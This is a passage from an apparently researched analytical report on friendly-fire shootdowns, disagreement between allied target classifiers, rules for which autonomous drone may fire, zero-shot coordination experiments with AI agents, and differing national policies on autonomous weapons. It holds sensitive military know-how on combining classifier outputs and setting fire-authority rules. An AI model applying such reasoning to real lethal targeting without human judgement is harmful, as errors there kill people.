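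The former pilot said that even three silent aircraft would not have justified an attack. The procedure is to query the other aircraft and, if that does not show it is friendly, to fly close enough to see what it is. An F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. But Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba the day before, and Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time of the shootdown.

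New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published three days later, links the shootdown to a recent dispute between the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the AI company Anthropic over weapons that could kill without human input. But it gives no evidence that AI identified the F-15s or chose to attack them. It considers a Patriot battery the most likely culprit, and concedes that the public may never learn whether software, people or both were at fault.

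If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a pilot probably decided to fire. If a Patriot was responsible, the case would resemble the shootdowns of 2003, in which the software followed fixed rules and did not learn. An AI system might still have added a wrong label to the information that reached the pilot or the battery, but nobody has reported that. The case is therefore not evidence of a danger from AI, though an inquiry could change that.

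New Lines reports that Kuwait had bought its fighters and its Patriots from the United States, which also provided training. The shootdown happened despite this similar hardware, which counts against blaming incompatible equipment, although the two air forces may still have used different codes, networks or procedures.

### The cruiser Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

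The Gettysburg and the jets belonged to the same navy and strike group, and the cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence. It was the most advanced cruiser of its class still in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. An early Fortune report (2024) noted that the mistake was hard to understand because ships in a strike group stay linked by radar and radio. The Navy published its investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out, and the findings explain why those links were not enough.

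The identification friend or foe (IFF) system and Link 16, the data network on which American ships and aircraft report their positions, should have shown the Gettysburg's crew that the jets were friendly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators' findings that both had been unreliable for weeks. The IFF display sometimes showed out-of-date information, left out replies or failed to match them with the tracks from the group's shared radar network. On the evening of the shootdown, Link 16 was down for about three hours.

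The sailors on watch believed that both systems were working. They had taken over in the control room while the jets were on their way back, and nobody had told them about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). They also thought that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The system showed the Super Hornets as unknown rather than friendly, and the crew took them for Houthi anti-ship missiles. The Hessen's crew had drawn a similar conclusion from a missing reply, although that drone was not transmitting, whereas here the fault was in the receiving ship.

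The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble. The Houthis had struck back sooner than expected after an American raid on Yemen, so commanders reassigned some of the returning strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. The ship had taken no part in planning the raid, and the air-defence briefing for that night did not reach every unit, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

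Much of this came from a lack of practice together. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. One official told investigators that the group had needed a joint training voyage longer than two days, with time to find what did not work and try something else. Investigators concluded that the lack of training had "adversely impacted interoperability" between the cruiser and the carrier's aircraft, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The literature usually describes interoperability as a problem between countries, but here it arose between a ship and the aircraft it was there to protect.

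Investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on people. They found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". After the first launch, a military lawyer on the group's staff noticed that a supposed cruise missile was marked as a friendly aircraft. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Only a very quick order could have stopped the second missile, which launched within about a minute of the first, but investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have intervened.

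Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Hawley made the same criticism of the Patriot crews of 2003. The Navy's short account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions poor training and cohesion and the crew's failure to speak up, but omits the IFF and Link 16. This makes human error seem to explain more of the shootdown than it did. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem went well beyond this class of ship and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, which its cruisers and destroyers share. Nothing in the published findings suggests that machine learning was involved.

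### The F-16 near Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, nine months into the war with Iran, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, CENTCOM gave the first public American explanation, a preliminary assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Iran's Revolutionary Guard had launched several drones and missiles at ships and American forces shortly before the F-16 went down.

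Little else is public. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an American official confirmed anonymously that American forces had fired on the jet. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. CENTCOM has not said what kind of aircraft fired, whether it had a crew or how the target was chosen. Any division of blame between AI, older automation and human error would be a guess until the full investigation ends.

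On the day of CENTCOM's statement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" for attacks by friendly units on American or allied forces. The new term is less precise, because in ordinary English it could also describe a strike on the wrong building. Anyone who compiles a list of these accidents will now have to search for both terms. Not all news organisations adopted the new term, and CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) still called the incident friendly fire.

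### What a shared network would have prevented

The Hessen's error is the one a shared network would most clearly have prevented. Somebody in the US military knew where the drone was, and a track on the frigate's screen would probably have stopped the launch. The main obstacle was that the drone's operators had not chosen to share its position with European ships. Technology was a lesser obstacle, since the US Navy had already brought frigates of the Hessen's class into a carrier group's air defence and certified them for it, according to marineforum.

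If the mission was secret, better software would not have changed that decision. The operators could have protected both the secret and the drone by giving one officer information on all American flights and the authority to tell an ally to hold fire without saying why. German officials said they had corrected the weakness but did not explain how.

Whether a shared air picture would have helped in Kuwait depends on facts that neither government has released. It would have helped a pilot who did not know that American fighters were nearby, but it would have been much less useful to one who had the right information and fired anyway, or whose equipment could not receive the shared picture.

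The Gettysburg already had a shared network, but it needed a clear warning that its IFF could not be trusted and sailors who would question a label based on it. As with the F/A-18 lost in 2003, extra connections would have helped only if they brought in independent evidence. Common equipment also allowed a single software problem to affect ships across the fleet. Allies who adopt one identification system would face the same risk of common-mode failure.

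Two separate command structures, one of which did not disclose a flight, therefore contributed to the Hessen's error but not to the Gettysburg's. Otherwise the two errors were alike. In both, a newly arrived ship was expecting an attack, received no friendly identification and took this as evidence of an enemy. Putting both missions under one command might have prevented the German error, but the Gettysburg made a worse one under a single command.

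Two known incidents of each kind do not show which is more likely, because the opportunities for error were unequal. Suppose American forces encounter American aircraft fifty times as often as their allies do. An equal number of mistakes would then mean that each encounter between allies was fifty times as dangerous. No military has published how often these encounters happen, so the four incidents are compatible with either a large extra risk from operating as separate national forces or almost none.

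### Effects on the alliances and the conflicts

Neither case of one ally firing on another caused a visible rift. After the Hessen fired, CENTCOM and the EU mission began a joint review of the incident and airspace safety, and the two operations continued side by side. The debate in German reporting was mostly about the navy's competence and its stock of missiles. After the Kuwaiti shootdown, CENTCOM thanked Kuwait's forces for their support, and Kuwait's military said the two countries had taken "joint technical measures". These official statements may leave out private anger, but there is no sign that either government withdrew cooperation.

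Luck made this easier, since the drone had no crew and everyone aboard the F-15s survived. Six American deaths would have strained relations with Kuwait more. But even deaths need not break an alliance, as the loss of the Tornado in 2003 showed.

There is also no sign that either mistake widened a conflict. The United States was already at war with Iran when Kuwait shot down the F-15s, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the same day that the losses were "not from hostile enemy fire". If the United States had blamed Iran for shooting down the three fighters, it might have felt pressure to respond.

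Iranian officials correctly said that another American aircraft had hit the F-16 over Hormuz, and they did so before the United States said it publicly, according to Toropin. Iran could have claimed that it brought down the jet itself, which would have made the cause harder to establish and might have invited retaliation. In the same period, American forces disabled a tanker that was trying to run their blockade of Iranian ports, but CENTCOM did not connect that to the loss of the jet.

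The adversaries contributed to these accidents mostly indirectly. Houthi attacks before the Gettysburg shootdown, and Iranian attacks before the losses over Kuwait and Hormuz, left crews tired, hurried or frightened. No public evidence shows that the Houthis or Iran tampered with IFF or data links, or knew of their weaknesses. An enemy that sends enough drones and missiles can make its opponents more likely to shoot at each other, even if it hasn't found a gap between allied systems.

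## When two AI systems identify the same target differently

None of the shootdowns described so far is known to have involved two AI systems that disagreed about a target. Josh Wallin imagined such a case in *Lessons in Learning*, the 2025 study for CNAS. In his scenario, set during a war in eastern Europe in 2035, a surveillance drone flying at 5,000 metres spots what looks like a tank among trees. A commander sends the only two loitering munitions available, which are drones that wait over an area and then dive onto a target. One labels the vehicle an enemy tank, and the other, from a different manufacturer, labels it with high certainty as a friendly personnel carrier. The munitions can still exchange labels, but jamming has cut them off from their operators. Their batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

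Wallin considers three ways the drones could handle the disagreement. They could defer to the surveillance drone, which may have the best sensors. They could treat any sign of a friendly vehicle as reason to call off the strike. Or each could follow its own logic, in which case one of them attacks. Wallin doesn't say which is right.

The study describes two classes of conflict between autonomous systems, both with features that conflicts between crewed vehicles lack. It also classifies systems on an "interoperability continuum" according to how well they work with each other. Two drones that can exchange labels but not resolve a disagreement would presumably sit somewhere in the middle. In this scenario, the drones identify the target differently and have no rule for what to do about it. Better data and some arithmetic can reduce the disagreement, but the allies have to agree on the rule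 in advance.

A human commander could face the same disagreement. In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine and senior NATO intelligence official, described a hypothetical case in which two member states each train a model on their own satellite images, with their own labelling conventions and priorities, then send the same NATO commander contradictory reports. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, and with what confidence, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026). Unlike the drones, the commander can telephone both capitals, but the call will not help much if neither country has recorded what data its model was trained on and how often it is wrong. Lynch wants common standards for documenting models for this reason.

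### Why classifiers disagree

Engineers train a target classifier on thousands of labelled images, from which it learns the features that separate one label from another. Two countries' images will differ in terrain, season and camera angle, and their analysts may also define the labels differently. If one country's analysts call every tracked vehicle with a large gun a tank, and another's use the word only for main battle tanks, the two classifiers will label a self-propelled howitzer differently even when each correctly applies its own country's definition.

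Two systems can also disagree because they use different sensors. A thermal camera picks up a warm engine under a camouflage net, while an ordinary camera picks up only the net. This disagreement can be useful because each sensor provides evidence that the other lacks.

A more dangerous cause is that the training images may not include allied vehicles. Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst, gives a hypothetical example in Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025). A coalition partner is driving a T-72, a Soviet-designed tank. The classifier labels it hostile with 89 per cent confidence because the T-72s in its training data were the enemy's. Many classifiers are likely to make such errors because they divide 100 per cent among a fixed list of labels. If the list has no entry for an allied T-72, or for "unknown", the score goes to other labels. A high score then means only that the vehicle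 looks more like one listed type than like the others.

Here national separation is a direct cause of the error, since an ally may have the missing pictures. Sharing them would fix the problem for vehicles that only allies use, but would help much less with the T-72, which both Russia and Ukraine operate. More photographs of the tank's shape would not show whose it is, so the classifier would need markings, a location report or a radio reply.

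Ruzic wants procurement officials to reject any targeting system that has not passed tests on allied, captured and repurposed vehicles, but concedes that the necessary data would be expensive and slow to collect.

Classifiers also disagree because each one learns from its own training data how common each kind of object is. If nine in ten vehicles in that data were enemy, the classifier will tend to label a blurred shape as enemy, which would be a good guess if the proportion were the same on the battlefield. This is the easiest cause of disagreement to correct, and correcting it can change the decision.

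### Combining two reports

Suppose country A's classifier gives a 95 per cent chance that a vehicle is an enemy, and country B's gives 10 per cent. Engineers trained A's classifier on images in which 90 per cent of the vehicles were enemy vehicles, and B's on images in which 50 per cent were. Averaging the two estimates gives 52.5 per cent, which makes the vehicle look about as likely to be an enemy as not.

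The average is misleading because the classifiers started from different probabilities. A's would have given a probability of 90 per cent before it examined the vehicle, and its image raised that only to 95. B's started at 50 per cent and its image lowered that to 10, so B's image contained much stronger evidence.

Odds make it possible to measure that evidence. A 95 per cent chance is odds of 19 to 1, and a 90 per cent chance is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing 19 by 9 gives about 2.1, so what A's classifier detected is about twice as likely to come from an enemy vehicle as from a friendly one. B's report is odds of 1 to 9, against starting odds of 1 to 1, so what it detected is nine times as likely to come from a friendly vehicle. The two pieces of evidence can then be multiplied together with the odds that apply in the area where the vehicle is:

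**combined odds = local odds × (A's reported odds ÷ A's training odds) × (B's reported odds ÷ B's training odds)**

If half the vehicles in the area are enemy, the local odds are 1, and the combined odds that the vehicle is enemy are 1 × 19/9 × 1/9 = 19/81, or about 0.235. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 19 per cent (0.235 ÷ 1.235) that the vehicle is enemy, so it is probably friendly.

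The correction is useful even with one report. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives a version for a single classifier from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. This version multiplies the score for each label by that label's true share, divides it by the label's share in training, and then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. A's score for "enemy" becomes 95 × 50/90, or 52.8, and its score for "friendly" becomes 5 × 50/10, or 25. After rescaling, "enemy" gets 68 per cent. A commander who requires 90 per cent confidence would not fire on the average of the two reports, but would fire on A's uncorrected report alone. The greater danger in this example is therefore a commander who has only A's report and does not correct it.

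These calculations depend on several assumptions. The main one is that only the mix of objects changes between training and use, while each kind of object looks the same. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) states this for a single classifier. The assumption fails when a classifier trained on desert images is used over snow, and the formula then turns one bad score into another. The reported percentages also have to be accurate, and Zhang and colleagues note that neural networks often give overconfident ones.

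Somebody also has to estimate what share of the vehicles in the area are enemy, because the chance that this one is depends heavily on that share. Given the same two reports, the chance is about 1 per cent if the share is 5 per cent, and 68 per cent if it is 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues offer a way to estimate the share from a classifier's own output. Their method counts the labels on the images classified with the most confidence, uses that count to correct the classifier's output for the image with the next highest confidence, adds the result to the count and repeats this for the remaining images. It beat the leading alternative on handwritten digits and small photographs. It would probably do worse on enemy armour, which may be hidden or mixed with decoys, unlike the objects in those images.

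Combining two reports also requires assuming that the classifiers' errors are independent once the vehicle's true identity is fixed. If the vehicle is friendly, for example, a mistake by A's classifier must not make a mistake by B's more likely. Without independence, the formula counts the same evidence twice. Suppose two copies of one classifier, trained on an even mix of vehicles, examine the same photograph and both report 90 per cent. The formula multiplies odds of 9 by odds of 9 and gives almost 99 per cent, even though the second copy adds no information.

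Allies need to exchange very little information to make the correction. A would only have to attach its training share to the report, or send the ratio of 19 to 9 instead of the percentage. Either would reveal far less about A's sensors than the raw images, which Lin-Greenberg found states are reluctant to hand over.

### Either may fire, or both must agree

Allies need a rule for who may fire when their systems disagree. Suppose each of two systems wrongly labels 2 per cent of friendly vehicles hostile, that their errors are independent and that both examine every vehicle. If either may fire without the other's agreement, the coalition will fire on a friendly vehicle whenever at least one system mislabels it. The chance of that is 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or 3.96 per cent. If both must agree before either fires, the chance is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. Out of 10,000 friendly vehicles, the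 coalition would fire on 396 under the first rule and 4 under the second, compared with 200 for a single system working alone.

Allies who never discuss the matter will end up with the more dangerous rule, because a drone that follows its own logic can fire without the other systems' agreement. The risk grows with each new system. If ten independent systems examine the same friendly vehicle and any of them may fire, the chance that at least one fires is about 18 per cent. This is the clearest way separate development could cause accidents, and it can happen even if no system is worse than the others.

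Requiring both systems to agree before firing means that they miss more real targets. If each system independently recognises 90 per cent of real enemies, the pair will attack 99 per cent of them when either may fire, but only 81 per cent when both must agree. Missing a parked tank may be acceptable, since another drone can look again later. Missing targets could be disastrous for a ship under missile attack, where the 19 missiles in 100 that get through might kill more people than friendly fire would. The right rule therefore depends on the target and on how long it would take to check.

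All these figures change if the systems tend to make the same mistakes. The chance that both are wrong about a friendly vehicle is 0.0004 + 0.0196r, where r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. A correlation of 0.1 raises the chance from 0.04 per cent to about 0.24 per cent, about six times as high. At 0.5 it is about 1 per cent. At 1 it is 2 per cent, the same as for one system alone, so adding the second system does not reduce the risk.

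Systems from different countries could easily make the same errors. Their makers may build on the same commercial model or train on the same public photographs, and the same camouflage can fool both systems' cameras. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, lists correlated failures among similar systems as a risk. The Patriot batteries that confirmed each other's false missile detection in 2003 are an older example, though they used fixed rules instead of a trained model.

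This weakens the case against separate development. Two systems that differ in data and design check each other better than two copies of one system, provided that the allies have agreed what to do when the systems disagree. News accounts of Lynch's speech differ on what the allies should share. Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026) paraphrases the general as wanting one common AI model, whereas Breaking Defense quotes a call for "common AI model documentation". Common documentation would help a commander weigh two conflicting identifications, while a common model would mostly prevent such conflicts, even when the identifications were wrong.

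### The case for behavioural standards

Since drones cannot improvise as human crews do, Wallin wants behavioural standards to settle such cases in advance. For the two drones in the scenario, a standard might say that neither attacks if either labels the vehicle friendly, and that a drone which loses contact with its partner holds fire. It would also need to say which drone attacks if both label the vehicle hostile, so that they do not collide or both get used up on a target that needs only one. Such a standard would take only a few sentences to write, but getting allies to accept it would be harder, because the country with the better classifier would sometimes have to let an enemy tank escape when its ally's worse classifier labelled it friendly.

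Yamada and Schaefer (2025) focus instead on communication. In *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, they call for the Pentagon to adopt one standard layer for sending messages and tasks to autonomous systems. They compare it to USB, which let computers connect to printers and scanners from any manufacturer. Both work for companies that sell military autonomy, Booz Allen and Shield AI, and they disclose this. Their standard would spare armies much custom engineering, but it would not have helped Wallin's drones, which could already communicate. Yamada and Schaefer also want companies to be free to innovate above and below the standard layer. The rule for handling disagreements between systems would probably sit above it, so each company would write its own.

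Wallin's study recommends that testers certify that systems work together, as well as testing each one alone. It also suggests that developers share simulation tools. Two manufacturers who never see each other's code might still produce compatible drones if each has to make its drones work in the same simulated battle. This could suit allies, who have more to hide from each other than two American companies do. However, it assumes that designers who share a goal and a test will produce compatible behaviour, and experiments show that they often do not.

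### What happens when separately trained agents meet

Computer scientists call the problem zero-shot coordination, where agents developed by different people must cooperate the first time they meet. Much of the research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Players take turns to give a limited hint, play a card or discard one. They have to lay the cards down in order by colour, and a perfect score is 25. The rules allow so few hints that good players attach extra meanings to them, such as "play your newest card".

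In 2020 Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained several agents to play a game by having each play repeatedly with itself (*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*). The agents scored almost 24 with the partner they had trained with. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, the average fell to 2.52, although all the agents had learned by the same method. They had settled on different private codes. In one pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

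Hu and colleagues explain the remedy with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Nothing distinguishes the nine, so two people who aim for the full point will match only one time in nine. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can also single out. Agents that practise with themselves never learn this, since they can always agree on one of the better levers. The researchers' method, Other-Play, secretly shuffles the labels (in Hanabi, the colours) for each player during training, so that codes based on arbitrary labels stop working.

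A year later, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested a method whose basic version produces agents that use no private conventions. The scores below are averages.

| Training method in Hanabi | With training partner | With separately trained partner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, two players | 23.97 | 2.52 | Hu and colleagues |
| Other-Play, two players | 23.93 | 15.32 | Hu and colleagues |
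| Other-Play with an extra exercise in judging cards, two players | 24.06 | 22.07 | Hu and colleagues |
| Other-Play, three players | 23.98 | 17.36 | *Off-Belief Learning* |
| Off-Belief Learning (basic), three players | 20.52 | 20.41 | *Off-Belief Learning* |

The last row has the lowest score with a familiar partner, but that score barely drops with an unfamiliar one. An ally that wants its drones to work with anyone else's may have to accept that they will work slightly less well with each other.

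Those agents knew nothing except Hanabi. Language models also know a lot about human habits, which might help them guess what a stranger will do. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 language models on mazes. Two models each received a map with about half the squares hidden and had to agree on a route by talking. Models that solved mazes well alone did worse when they worked with an identical copy of themselves. In mixed pairs, the result depended heavily on which model spoke first. Since identical copies also struggled, separate development can't explain the whole problem. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found no special penalty for mixing models in Hanabi. Teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, and teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams that combined one Grok 3 Mini with one or more copies of o4-mini scored between those averages. The paper describes this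 evidence as preliminary.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that is closer to the problem of the two drones. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to say which it is. The pair gains 10 points if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, but they have never agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair a net gain of 5. When the players are strangers, removing the wall is the best choice.

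In a game where a light had to stand for cat or dog, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that either meaning was arbitrary, but still decided that "on" meant cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning of "on" was dog. Each choice was reasonable on its own, but the two were incompatible. Some of the models that wrote programs to play the game relied on alphabetical order, which puts cat before dog in English but dog before cat in German (*Hund*, *Katze*). Allies who label their data in different languages could have the same kind of mismatch without noticing.

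The researchers then gave all the models the same few sentences of advice, which were to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. Alice consistently removed the wall, and the pairs earned their safe 5 points. This advice is very close to a behavioural standard, and it worked between models from different developers. Across nine games, it reduced failures in six for one model and in five for another. But it made agents too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played, and it helped much less with models that wrote programs. A military standard that required drones to hold fire whenever they were unsure would probably also make them too cautious.

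Most of the models in those tests were about a year old. On 30 November 2026 Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues published *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, which reports much better results with newer models. They gave each model two hours to write a program that would play with unknown partners. The model received no strategy and could test its program only against itself. The researchers then paired programs from separate sessions.

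In Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen, agents with standard training scored 154 on one layout with their own partner and −55 with a separately trained partner. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 134 in both cases. Programs written by different developers' models also worked together, and the best-matched pair was Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Yokai, a memory game, separately written programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people. However, the score for Claude Opus 5's programs fell from 209 to 120 on one kitchen layout when they were paired with separately written partners, and weaker models generally did worse.

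The two sets of results are compatible because Hayler and colleagues gave their models one attempt to choose a move or write a program, while Chirra and colleagues let theirs test and revise, which they found essential for consistently good results. Newer models alone may not be enough. In Hayler and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to remove the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Chirra and colleagues also provide the best evidence that written conventions help. They paired the programs in Hanabi with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players. The bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. When the models had not seen the conventions, programs by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 7.42 with the bot, and programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87. After the models had read a short description of the conventions, the averages rose to 18.54 and 20.25. The description closed most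 of the gap between each model's average and the bot's score with itself, and it helped GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker model, more.

### How far the games apply to combat

Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world. Combat differs from these games in ways that mostly make coordination harder. A Hanabi player never mistakes a red card for a blue one, so the game tests how agents act together, not whether they recognise a target. All the players know the rules and want the same score, while allies may disagree about which strikes are lawful. The language models had probably learned from much of the same text, which may have led them to similar conventions. Two countries' classifiers, trained on secret national data, would have less in common.

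Average scores are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Chirra and colleagues ran 1,024 games for each pairing. Even if a pair never failed in that many games, its true failure rate could be as high as about three in a thousand. Patriot's error rate per flight in 2003 was far lower than that, and the US Air Force still took away Patriot crews' authority to fire on their own. None of the games included an enemy or a neighbouring state, so they can't be used to judge whether an enemy would exploit a failure or whether a failure would start a wider conflict.

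In 2020 every Hanabi agent did very well in its own developer's tests, but those tests did not show that it would fail with an unfamiliar partner. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers still test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon have to interact with each other. Allies who test their drones separately could likewise each certify a drone as safe, then send them into battle together without knowing that the combination is unsafe.

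Two allies could test for disagreement between their classifiers fairly simply by running both on the same images, including pictures of each other's vehicles, and counting how often both classify a friendly vehicle as hostile. They would have to exchange the labels and a set of test images, but not their models or training data. The count would show whether checking with a second ally's classifier cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent or leaves it almost unchanged. No ally appears to have published such a count.

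## One strike under different national rules

Allies whose systems identify a target in the same way may still disagree about whether they may attack it. Suppose country A's surveillance drone films a truck-mounted rocket launcher 20 kilometres from a coalition column. Country B's software labels the launcher, predicts that it will be ready to fire in four minutes and picks the nearest weapon, an armed drone from country C that can hit the launcher in ninety seconds. What happens next depends on the authority threshold.

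If a human must approve each attack, an officer has about two and a half minutes to accept or refuse the software's proposal. An officer watching live video could call off the strike if a bus pulled up beside the enemy launcher. But the video belongs to A, and C's officer may see only B's label. If the enemy jams the drone's radio link, the approval never arrives and the enemy launcher fires.

Alternatively, C may allow autonomous attack inside an approved area. That morning a commander drew a box on the map, set the hours and listed the kinds of target. If the launcher is in the box, the drone attacks without asking anyone, even if its link is jammed. But the commander made that judgement several hours earlier, when nobody knew about the bus. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a similar example. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against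 a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original approval allows the drones to hunt the tanks one by one.

Under a rule that allows self-defence without specific approval, C's drone may destroy the launcher wherever it is, because the launcher is about to fire on coalition troops. The drone's authority to strike then depends on B's prediction that the launcher will fire. C may apply the rule only to attacks on its own soldiers, in which case that authority also depends on whose troops are in the column.

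### Oktenli's argument

Now suppose A requires human approval of each attack, B allows attacks inside the box, and C treats the strike as self-defence. The drone belongs to C, so it fires. A then learns that its camera led to a strike its rules would have forbidden.

Oktenli argues that NATO has made this outcome more likely by standardising machines but not authority. The alliance has a plan for introducing autonomous systems, principles for using AI and regular exercises, but no rule for whose threshold applies when two allies' thresholds differ. One member's permissive rule can therefore commit the others to consequences they never authorised. Oktenli calls this escalation through "diffusion", as distinct from escalation caused by enemies misreading each other.

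How far the strike commits A depends largely on the adversary, which might retaliate against C alone or against the airfield that A's drone flew from. A's government could disown the strike, but not very convincingly, because A found the target. Oktenli accepts that none of this is yet a crisis. The example of a strike split between systems with different degrees of autonomy comes from the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where a loitering munition might choose its own target while a person confirmed the follow-up attack. Azerbaijan ran that campaign under its own command, so it is evidence that such strikes work, but not that allies' rules conflict during them.

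### What the national texts require

Oktenli calls the divergence among allies "documented rather than hypothetical" and cites American and German policy. The middle case, in which a drone picks its own target inside an area a commander has approved, is a useful test of both policies.

| Text | Standard of human control | Could the drone attack inside an approved area? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes, after a senior review or under an exemption |
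| German coalition agreement (2021) | Rejects lethal weapons entirely outside human control | Unclear, since a person drew the area |
| British defence AI policy (2022) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Yes in principle, since limits set in advance can count |
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) | "Appropriate human-machine interaction" and a way to switch the system off | Left to each member |

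The American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its standard of human judgement has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement varies with the situation.

Even American descriptions of the policy conflict. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington think tank's analysis of the directive's previous version, found no requirement for a human in the loop and noted that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy. An ally would therefore expect a human to approve every American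 attack if it relied on the official's statement, but not if it read the directive.

The directive's 2023 text may also be out of date. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and then review it every year. The memorandum calls for AI systems to be interoperable across American security agencies, but mentions allies only in connection with sharing intelligence on foreign AI.

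Congress also included a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons in its defence act for fiscal 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 act that would require human supervision, a means of intervening and a fail-safe return to manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would make the standard of human judgement more concrete, but none of these requirements clearly rules out an attack inside an approved area.

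The parties behind the German agreement also promised to press for an international ban on the weapons they rejected. A new government took office in May 2025, so the agreement is evidence only of Germany's earlier position. Britain's policy allows humans to exercise control by supervising a system live or by limiting how it operates. A Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 added procedures for making military AI dependable. NATO kept its six principles when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The principles also cover lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability and bias, but, as Oktenli observes, they set no threshold.

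These texts differ on whether to ban some weapons and on vocabulary. Oktenli notes that NATO's expert bodies have used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects. But all four texts could be compatible with the same strike. The thresholds that would decide a real case are in each country's rules of engagement, which are mostly secret. So the gap Oktenli describes is plausible, but the published policies do not show how wide it is.

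### Who answers for the strike

If the drone hits the bus, Oktenli sees three parties that could be responsible: the state whose drone fired, the state whose sensor found the target, and the commander who set the threshold by configuring the network. No one has decided in advance which of them it would be.

International law only partly settles who is responsible. A state is responsible for what its own armed forces do, so responsibility would fall first on C. Under articles the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state that helps another commit an unlawful act shares responsibility if it knew the circumstances. A knew it was sending video to a targeting network, but probably did not know about this strike until it was over. B's position is the least clear, because its software proposed the attack but perhaps none of its people saw the proposal.

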